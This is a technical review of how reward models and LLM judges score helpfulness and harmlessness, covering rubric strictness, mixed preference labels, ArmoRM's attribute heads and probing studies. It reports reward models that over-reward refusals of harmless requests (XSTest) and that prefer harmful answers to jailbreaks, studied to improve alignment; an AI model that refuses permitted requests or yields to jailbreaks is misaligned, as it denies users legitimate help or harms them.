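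Liu and colleagues attribute the disputes to how strictly each judge applies the rubric. In one of the two they describe, the question was whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother may be overridden. An essential criterion required the answer to say it should not be, but the answer said overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini's rating looks more like a failure to apply the rubric than leniency.

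The other answer named the correct hormone but left out a term that the rubric required. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 and DeepSeek gave it 2.63. Both ratings are defensible here. The standard prompt listed the criteria without weights, which left each judge to determine how much an omission should lower the score.

### What a constant shift in strictness can change

Lowering every score by the same amount leaves rankings and correlations unchanged. It also doesn't change which of two answers wins under a weighted average, because both averages fall equally.

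A constant shift can change any decision that depends on the scores themselves, such as whether an answer meets a minimum score for harmlessness. It can also change which answer wins when a developer multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores. In the example about cleaning products, the full explanation scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while the referral scored 0.25 and 1, so the explanation won by 0.5 to 0.25. If a stricter judge lowers both safety scores by 0.4, the referral wins by 0.15 to 0.1.

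Sunkavalli measured the effect on which Portuguese essays passed, with a pass mark of 600 points. Of all the essays, 56% passed on their human scores but failed on those from Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Correcting for Nova Lite's average strictness, using 100 human-scored essays, reduced that share to 10%. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result.

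A single correction can't remove disagreements about particular essays, or strictness that varies with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on better essays than on weaker ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Even a constant difference in strictness can lose information at the ends of a scale. If two answers deserve 4 and 5 out of 5, a judge that is one point more lenient gives both a 5.

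In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the same rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. One judge scoring every answer higher than another by the same amount can't explain this range, because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same prompt, which cancels out any constant difference. The judges may have ranked answers differently or left different gaps between them, though some of the range could also be chance variation between training runs.

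GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which may have favoured the model trained on its own ratings. When Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the same answers, that model's score fell from 0.339 to 0.308. The model trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 0.332 and moved ahead of it.

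## What a reward model learns from mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data

A reward model has no rubric, so any tradeoff it makes between helpfulness and harmlessness must come from the labels on its training pairs. Each label in Anthropic's 2022 dataset concerns only one of the two qualities, so no annotator stated how much of one to trade for the other.

### An exchange rate that nobody chose

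An answer that declined would usually lose to one that helped when a worker asked for ordinary help, but would usually win when the worker was red-teaming. The training loss doesn't include which question the worker was answering, so one reward model trained on all the pairs has to fit both patterns. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context.

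Take a single prompt with two answers, a refusal and a full reply. Suppose the refusal always wins on harmlessness and always loses on helpfulness, and a share $m$ of the labels concerns harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when

$$r(\text{refusal}) - r(\text{reply}) = \ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If half the labels concern harmlessness, the full reply and the refusal score the same. If a quarter do, the full reply leads by 1.1 points, and if three quarters do, the refusal leads by 1.1. A developer who adds more red-teaming data can therefore unintentionally change how much weight the reward model gives harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

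With more than two answers, how the reward model ranks any two of them also depends on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on mixed labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can fit any set of scores.

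Suppose a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness labels, as Safe RLHF defines them, for the four answers to the grocery-store question. The table shows how many of the other three answers each answer beats.

| Answer | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan | 3 | 0 | $3 - 3m$ |
| One vague tip | 2 | 1 | $2 - m$ |
| Refusal that suggests a food bank | 1 | 3 | $1 + 2m$ |
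| Flat refusal | 0 | 2 | $2m$ |

The food-bank refusal replaces the complete plan as the top-ranked answer when $m$ rises above 0.4. At $m = 0.45$ it ranks first even though 55% of the direct comparisons between the two favour the plan. It ranks higher because it beats the flat refusal on both qualities, and those wins do not depend on how bad the plan is.

Borda count also ignores how much each comparison matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. Averaging the benefit over all users would favour mentioning the grant, but Borda count favours leaving it out. The same problem arises when comparing harms, because a rude remark and a workable poison recipe can each lose a comparison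 by one label. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Two things limit the damage from mixing the labels. If every hidden criterion ranks two answers the same way, mixing can't reverse their order. This follows from the theorem that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) works through. The prompt may also indicate which kind of label to expect. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed reward models may in effect classify a request as reasonable or harmful and then score the answer accordingly. A model that does this well can usually score answers correctly when the request is clearly harmful, such as one for a burglary plan, or clearly reasonable, such as one to edit a poem. The exchange rate matters most for requests that resemble both kinds, such as the question about cleaning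 products.

### The effect on jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, its harmlessness pairs, and both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
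|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost 4.4 points of helpfulness accuracy and still scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers attribute those high scores to the harmful answers' helpfulness, which raises their combined score. The result fits that explanation, but jailbreaks also disguise the request, so the model may have failed to detect that some of them were harmful.

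### Fifty-four small reward models

The most detailed study of the conflict is *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Eshaan Tanwar and Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen. They trained reward models from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, its harmlessness pairs or a mixture of both. They used three random seeds for each combination, producing 54 reward models, and tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

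The table gives average accuracy. XSTest, one of the harmlessness benchmarks, contains both harmful requests that an assistant should refuse and harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Test | Helpful models | Harmless models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| 8 harmlessness tasks | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
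| XSTest, should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than specialised ones, though on the helpfulness tasks they score less than 1 point lower on average. One likely reason is the mixture of training data. The training set had 161,000 pairs, and Anthropic's harmlessness data had about 42,000, so roughly a quarter of the labels probably concerned harmlessness.

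The loss on harmlessness tasks is larger, but most of those tasks reward refusal, so a reward model that preferred every refusal would do very well on them. On XSTest, the harmless models choose the refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpful models almost always choose the answer that complies. With equal weight on requests that deserve a refusal and requests that don't, both kinds of specialist average about 50%, no better than chance, and the mixed models average 75%. Mixed training taught the models to distinguish the two kinds of request, which neither kind of specialist had learned to do.

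#### Behavioural retention

To measure what the mixed models lost, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 56.7% on helpfulness tasks and 62.3% on harmlessness tasks. The share was highest, at 95.8%, on one of the sets from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following. It was lowest, at 23.8%, on an adversarial set from LLMBar, where a poor answer looks good on the surface. The researchers infer that joint training preserves broad habits but not finer skills.

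The denominator makes that inference doubtful. If two specialists always choose opposite answers, one of them is right on every item, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The real specialists come close to this. On the XSTest requests that call for refusal, retention is 0.864 and accuracy is 86.1%. Average retention and accuracy are also close, at 0.567 and 50.4% for helpfulness tasks and 0.623 and 60.6% for harmlessness tasks.

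Retention can also be low even if mixing destroyed nothing. On the LLMBar set with the lowest retention, the helpful models got 23.5% of items right and the harmless models got 74.3%. A mixed model that made all the same choices as the helpful model would have a retention of at most about 0.32.

#### Weaker margins

Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. The formula for two answers predicts smaller gaps when labels conflict, so a narrow lead for a disputed answer may accurately reflect the reward model's data.

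Mixed training probably narrows the reward gaps more than it should, though. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted human choices with about the right confidence, while models trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident. Rubric scores added to a mixed model's reward are likely to have more influence than they would with a specialised model, because the mixed model's reward gaps are smaller.

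### Adversarial instruction-following

The harmless models scored 64% to 74% on LLMBar's four adversarial sets, compared with 21% to 41% for the helpful models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive or adversarial prompts.

The baselines suggest a simpler explanation. Each LLMBar item offers two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 21% is following a cue that favors the worse answer. That cue is probably an eager, elaborate style, since these sets pair a worse answer that looks helpful with a better one that looks plainer. If a harmless model had learned the opposite preference from red-teaming data, it would score well without understanding the instructions any better.

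That model should do badly wherever the more elaborate answer really is better, and the harmless models did. They scored 18% and 16% on AlpacaEval's easy and hard sets, while the helpful models scored 87% and 96%. Reversing every choice the helpful models made would give 59% to 79% on the adversarial LLMBar sets, and 13% and 4% on the two AlpacaEval sets, which is fairly close to the harmless models' results.

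A reversed cue is less useful on RewardBench 2, where each item has four answers and chance is 25%. The harmless models scored 26% on precise instructions and 33% on factuality, compared with 23% and 28% for the helpful models. The gap was larger on a third set, which tests whether answers stay on topic, where the harmless models scored 37% and the helpful models 21%. The harmless models may therefore be somewhat more robust, but a convincing test would need pairs in which the more elaborate answer is correct half the time.

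### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also selected the 10% of neurons in each model with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. They then ablated these neurons by setting their activations to zero and repeated the tests.

Ablating the neurons lowered the harmless models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers conclude that the neurons support one objective and inhibit the other.

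General damage to the models would produce much the same pattern. Seventeen of the 25 tasks are choices between two answers, where chance is 50%. Ablation moved 33 of the 34 average scores on these tasks, 17 for each kind of specialist, closer to 50%. The harmless models rose from 6% to 33% on XSTest requests that should be answered, and fell from 99% to 71% on those that should be refused. Weakening whatever signal a reward model follows will usually improve it if it is wrong 94% of the time. The experiment does show that these neurons carry much of the signal, and more of it than randomly chosen neurons do.

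The helpful and harmless models shared about 50% of their selected neurons, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. However, each pair of models began as the same language model, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text. Comparing the selections with the most active neurons in the original language model would show how much of the overlap came from preference training.

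Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons that only one specialist had selected lowered it by at most slightly more than 1 point. To test whether the two objectives use the shared neurons in compatible ways, the researchers replaced the mixed model's activations with those from each specialist in turn. They scored a task +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions.

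The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. This is the best evidence in the paper that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The effect doesn't extend to helpfulness tasks, where the average was −0.04. The measure is also noisy, since another random selection of neurons averaged 0.00 on the harmlessness tasks.

### Larger reward models

The largest model in that study has 1.7 billion parameters, and the accuracy lost by mixing the data had already fallen sharply by that size. The table compares each mixed model's accuracy on held-out Anthropic pairs with the average accuracy of its two specialists.

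| Starting model | Average of specialists | Mixed | Cost of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 points |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 points |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 point |

The GPT-2 models show no such trend. They lost 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest, although the largest model's results varied widely between seeds.

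Bai and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the share of harmlessness pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while keeping the total at 42,000 pairs. Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below chance on the other kind, but when the data was mixed, larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When they multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten in another test, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest.

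This suggests that results from small models overstate the conflict in larger ones, at least for requests like those in the training data. A larger model is probably better at recognising which kind of request it has been given. In Tanwar and Atanasova's results, the 1.7-billion-parameter mixed model averaged 83% across the two parts of XSTest, and the 135-million-parameter one averaged 68%. But the larger model scored below chance on all four adversarial LLMBar sets, at 27% to 40%.

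Making a reward model larger doesn't resolve the conflict over requests that either kind of worker might have made, because the best-fitting score still depends on the mixture of labels. Results from the small models also don't show whether larger networks keep the two objectives in separate neurons, or how a reward model would behave after training on more recent data with finer definitions of harm.

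### Rankings in RMB

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness appears to persist in larger models. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on requests from real users, 2,134 for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness. Among ten leading models, those that ranked higher on one quality tended to rank lower on the other (Spearman correlation of −0.57). The researchers conclude that it is hard for a reward model to excel at both.

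The definition of harmlessness probably doesn't explain the trade-off, because it already rewards some helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote up to five features of a harmless response to each request, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how many of those features it had. Of two equally harmless answers, the one that offers more guidance should score higher, much as in the BeaverTails guide. The published scoring prompt for harmlessness even includes a question about how helpful the response is.

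The choice of ten models matters more. The −0.57 correlation matches their helpfulness and harmlessness ranks on the benchmark's harder test, where a model must rank the best answer above every worse one. Across all 19 models that Zhou and colleagues scored on this test, the correlation is 0.55, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too. Selecting the strongest models overall can alone create a negative correlation, because a model with a mediocre helpfulness score gets into the top group only if its harmlessness score is high.

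Most of the ten aren't reward models in the usual sense. Five are general language models prompted to compare answers, and two are critics trained to write out their choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on helpfulness and last on harmlessness, but the researchers note that such models sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, which is a different problem from a reward model trading one quality for the other. Among the eight models in the benchmark that return a numerical score, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.19, which is too weak in such a small sample to support or rule out a trade-off.

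### Keeping the two objectives apart

The direct remedy is to train a separate reward model for each quality, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF. The developer then has to choose openly how to combine the scores, instead of leaving their relative weight to depend on the number of labels for each quality. Training separate models requires a record of which question each annotator was answering, which may not exist if, for example, annotators read the same instructions differently.

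Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that works without one. Their reward model returns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, it returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that wins under one kind of label and loses under the other should get a large $\sigma$. On Anthropic's data, the method detected the mixture without being told of it. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% for the two combined.

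A cautious developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean. Suppose Answer A about cleaning products has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and Answer B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 (again, invented numbers). A ranks higher by the mean, but B ranks higher at the first percentile, where A scores −1.5 and B scores 0.1.

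Ranking answers by the first percentile of their predicted scores, instead of the mean, reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the reward model preferred the harmful answer. In a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, the share fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreaks and had a helpfulness accuracy of 68.2%. The improvement on jailbreaks came entirely from ranking by the first percentile, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked by the mean.

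The percentile also sets a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but one that the developer can see and change. The helpfulness test used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show what happens to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The two kinds of label are most likely to conflict on those questions, and a low percentile would push the reward model towards rewarding refusals.

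## Whether a reward model's named attributes measure what they say

Some reward models score each attribute separately, using outputs called attribute heads. A developer can see whether an answer lost on helpfulness or safety, and compare each head's score with the score on the matching line of a rubric. Both uses assume that each head measures the attribute it is named after.

### How ArmoRM produces a score

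Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, an open reward model with 19 attribute heads, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 language model. They describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM scores an answer in four steps.

1. The language model processes the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. Its final internal state, or hidden state, is a list of 4,096 numbers, $f(x,y)$.
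2. Each head multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results, which gives $r_i = w_i \cdot f(x,y)$.
3. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each head, $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbosity}}$.
4. A small network called the gate uses the prompt alone to set 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The final score is $R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'$.

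ArmoRM's heads are named after the ratings they were trained to predict. Five come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback, five from a dataset about code, and three from general quality ratings. Two of the heads are for helpfulness, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept similar attributes separate when different raters had scored them with different rubrics.

The only safety head, "beavertails-is-safe", was trained on 30,000 BeaverTails examples labeled 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, so at best it measures safety by BeaverTails' broad definition.

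Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate last, on preference pairs from ten datasets, with the language model and the heads frozen. The loss depended only on whether the final score put the chosen answer first. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. They tested only the final score, not the individual heads.

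### Why a good ranking doesn't validate the heads

Suppose the safety head has learned to reward politeness as well as safety. A user asks for a burglary plan, and the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. In this invented example, which ignores the verbosity correction, a curt refusal scores 0.7 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.60. A polite, detailed plan scores 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 0.56. The refusal correctly wins. But a warmer refusal might score 0.9 for safety without being any safer, and a benchmark that only checks which response wins would never detect the problem.

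A reward model can rank responses well without predicting separate attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained to predict five attributes with one trained to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 to 92.4.

The gate's weights alone also don't reliably show why an answer won. In the burglary example, the safety head contributes 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.16, in favour of the refusal, and the helpfulness head contributes 0.12 in favour of the plan. If both answers had the same safety score, the safety head would contribute nothing, despite its weight of 0.8. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore recommend interpreting a head by multiplying its weight by the difference between the answers' scores.

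They tested this on their own reward models, which have 20 unlabelled heads, rather than on ArmoRM. From pairs of Reddit answers, they picked the examples that best represented each head, either by the gate's weight or by the head's contribution. The head and the full model preferred the same answer on 77.9% of the examples chosen by weight and 93.4% of those chosen by contribution. Some of that gain is automatic, since a head that contributes a lot to the score difference between two answers will usually agree with the total. Under either method, removing the head changed the full model's choice on only about 8% of the examples, so a single head rarely decided the outcome even on its most typical examples.

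Researchers already use ArmoRM's heads as measurements. *DCRM* (2025), which studies the quality of preference pairs, finds that honesty, code complexity and instruction-following account for over half of the change in reward between the worse and better answers. Code complexity is an odd attribute to find among the top three unless many of those prompts were about programming. The code complexity head may be responding to some general quality of the text.

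### Why the heads rise and fall together

People's ratings of different attributes correlate, and heads that reproduced those ratings perfectly would too, so a strong correlation between two heads doesn't show that one of them is mislabelled. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a baseline for these correlations from 21,362 answers, each rated by at least three people on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness and how well annotators agreed on it, with agreement measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

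| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.9 between the helpfulness and verbosity heads would be a sign of a fault, but the same correlation between helpfulness and correctness would not, because those two share about 89% of their variance in these ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads correlated highly with verbosity, so they added the correction. They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation zero on answers from UltraFeedback, but it may not be zero on other answers.

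There are at least three reasons why heads correlate, and only some of them are faults.

The first is the labels. The same person rates all five attributes, so an impression of one can affect the others, a halo effect that also occurs in judges. A rough calculation suggests that this happened in HelpSteer2. If agreement between two annotators is 0.79, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the correlation between the two could then be no higher than about 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The observed correlation is 0.94, which suggests that the errors were related. The margin is small, though, and the limit is less exact because the researchers had filtered out many of the ratings that disagreed most.

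Attributes are also related in real answers; for example, an incorrect answer is seldom helpful. The strength of the relationship depends on which answers people rate. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in HelpSteer but at 0.50 in HelpSteer2, probably because HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models and averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, which left little room for variation.

A general impression of quality only partly explains people's ratings of models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people who said an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on it, with a coefficient of 0.93. The coefficient was 0.29 after the researchers removed perceived quality common to all the attributes, and close to zero when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. People can evidently tell the attributes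 apart to some extent, so a reward model could in principle learn the difference from them.

The third reason is the shared hidden state. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the same set-up as ArmoRM, in which every head is a weighted sum of one set of numbers, and assumes that the attribute scores together correlate positively with overall preference. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those numbers across answers, the covariance between two heads is

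$$\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$$

Two heads can produce correlated scores even if their weights don't overlap. Suppose one head uses only the first number in the hidden state and another uses only the second. If those two numbers correlate at 0.8 across answers, so do the scores. Making the weights more distinct wouldn't fix this, because the correlation comes from the underlying language model.

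Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to compare directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity inside ArmoRM. The cosine similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The range was 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward, which has one output and no named attributes, so the overlap is not limited to models that score named attributes.

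### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A controlled comparison can separate these causes, while correlations can't. It uses two answers that differ clearly in one attribute and hardly at all in the others. The head for that attribute should rank them correctly, and the other heads should give them nearly equal scores. Testing a safety head this way requires pairs that differ only in safety and pairs that are equally safe but differ in helpfulness.

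An informal audit tested whether ArmoRM's attribute heads measure what their names say. An online forum's filter rejected the write-up as produced with a language model's help, so the figures are tentative. The audit used HelpSteer2 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 on the rest. The verbosity head picked the more verbose answer in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity head picked the more complex one in 86% of 35. The helpfulness head picked the more helpful answer only 67% of the time. Helpfulness closely follows correctness in people's ratings, so pairs that separate the two are unusual and may be more affected by rating errors.

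The audit can't show whether the safety head measures only safety, because HelpSteer2 has no rating for harm. The audit also reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which aren't among the 19 that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list, so it may have attached some names to the wrong outputs.

Rewriting answers can also create such pairs. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to change one attribute of an answer, but the rewrite usually changes other things too, such as grammar or tone. The method therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, then compares the rewards for the two rewrites, since both contain the language model's incidental changes.

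Suppose the full answer about cleaning products has a reward of 2.0. A rewrite without the warnings gets 1.2, and a second rewrite that puts the warnings back gets 1.7. Comparing the original with the first rewrite attributes 0.8 points to the warnings. Comparing the two rewrites attributes 0.5 to the warnings and the other 0.3 to rewriting. The second estimate is reliable only if both rewrites introduce similar side effects. If removing the warnings also made the answer more abrupt, and restoring them made it gentler again, the estimate would still include the effect of tone.

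*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar pairs for training instead of testing. A language model edits a rejected answer to improve one attribute, or a chosen answer to worsen one. The edit is meant to leave everything else the same. The method also pairs a prompt with two answers to a different prompt and labels them a tie, to train the reward model not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

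### What drives the score of an ordinary reward model

Most reward models have no attribute heads, but researchers can still estimate which qualities their scores depend on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on summaries, web answers and synthetic instructions, and the other on the same data plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

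GPT-4 Turbo labelled the text of 160,800 Anthropic pairs for 19 yes-or-no features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. The researchers then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$, and $\alpha$ absorbs differences between prompts. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

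The harmlessness coefficient was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the one trained on Anthropic's data, while the eloquence coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had the intended effect, but eloquence still had about 40% as much weight as harmlessness in the second model. A rubric that scored only harm would give eloquence no weight, so it could rank a well-written harmful answer and a clumsy harmless one differently from the second model.

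These coefficients show only associations. Texts that GPT-4 Turbo labels as harmless may also differ in ways the other features don't cover, and its labels may reflect a different standard of harmlessness from the annotators'. A separate test gives more direct evidence that style matters, because the researchers changed the text itself. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often increased the second model's disagreement with the human labels.

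The second model had trained on this dataset, but even without the rewriting it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. The table divides the pairs by whether each model's ranking matched the human label.

| First model | Second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicts | Matches | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicts | Contradicts | 18% | 34% |
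| Matches | Contradicts | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people much less often, 34% of the time, on the pairs that the reward models got "wrong". Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy labels explain part of the 26%. That is plausible, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers. However, GPT-4 Turbo counted as agreeing only if it found the chosen answer strictly better, so the other 66% includes some pairs in which it found no difference.

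The 8% of pairs that went from right to wrong are harder to explain by the labels alone, because training should have moved the model towards the labels. A model with 435 million parameters fits all the pairs with one set of weights, so a change that corrects many rankings can reverse others.

### Decoding an attribute from the hidden state

*Probing Preference Representations* takes another approach and looks for the attributes inside the model. It freezes a series of reward models and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute label from the hidden state. The harmlessness labels come from Safe RLHF's research group, and the labels for HelpSteer's five attributes come from that dataset's ratings. On the easier version, with two labels per attribute, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the Llama baseline. The paper concludes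 that reward models capture these preferences effectively.

Two unrelated models, RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, though in a different order, most likely because their probes always guessed the most common label. If so, guessing would average 74.4% across the six attributes, which puts the baseline less than 1 point above guessing and the better reward model about 5 points above it. Nearly all of the better model's advantage comes from harmlessness, where it scored 90.9% and guessing would give about 54.5%. On the other five attributes, it scored at most 0.2 points above guessing.

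Harmlessness, at least, seems to be decodable from the hidden state. But the baseline also reached 80.4% on it, and a language model can represent harm simply because it has learned to understand text. A probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, and the reward may not depend on it.

Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, one for harm and one for fluency, which vary independently. A probe can read harm perfectly from the first number, but if the reward equals the second, making an answer more harmful doesn't change its reward.

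The same paper also tries to identify which attributes a reward depends on, but its method can't show this. It groups hidden states by attribute label, finds the centre of each group, and treats a short distance to a centre as a sign that the reward depends on that attribute. For example, a request for instructions to make a pipe bomb falls near the harmlessness centres. These distances are calculated from hidden states alone, so reversing the sign of every reward would reverse the model's ranking of answers but leave the distances unchanged.

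The named attributes may still be useful as a measure of confidence. When the researchers discarded training examples far from every centre, the language model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. This fits the idea that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers, whichever attributes they use.

How much a component of a reward model adds to the reward also doesn't reliably show how much the reward depends on it. Nadaf split the reward into contributions from 64 internal components, then replaced each component's output for a preferred answer with its output for the rejected one. The average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, replacing the component with the largest contribution had almost no effect,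 while replacing one in the first layer changed the reward by 30 points.

Early components feed every later one, so replacing them is bound to disrupt the later ones. Each model's average comes from only three preference pairs. By default, the library also represents ArmoRM as the plain average of its 19 heads, which leaves out the gate's changing weights.

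## How often reward models and rubric scores disagree

A reward model whose attribute heads don't measure what their names suggest could still rank answers much as a rubric does. We can test this directly by measuring how often the reward model and the rubric prefer the same answer in a pair.

### A reward model compared with attribute ratings

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to score both answers in each preference pair from five public datasets. They then counted how often the answer with the better label also had the higher reward.

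Two of the datasets take their labels from attribute ratings, so the comparison is close to one between a rubric and a reward model. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores. For HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues built the pairs by comparing answers' mean scores from human raters. TuluDPO (272,898 pairs) and ORPO (44,218 pairs) are mixtures from many sources. Code-Preference-Pairs has over 55,000 pairs of programs, with bugs deliberately inserted in the worse program of each pair.

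FsfairX agreed with the labels on 70% to 80% of pairs in every dataset except the code one, where agreement was higher. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make it easier to tell which program is better.

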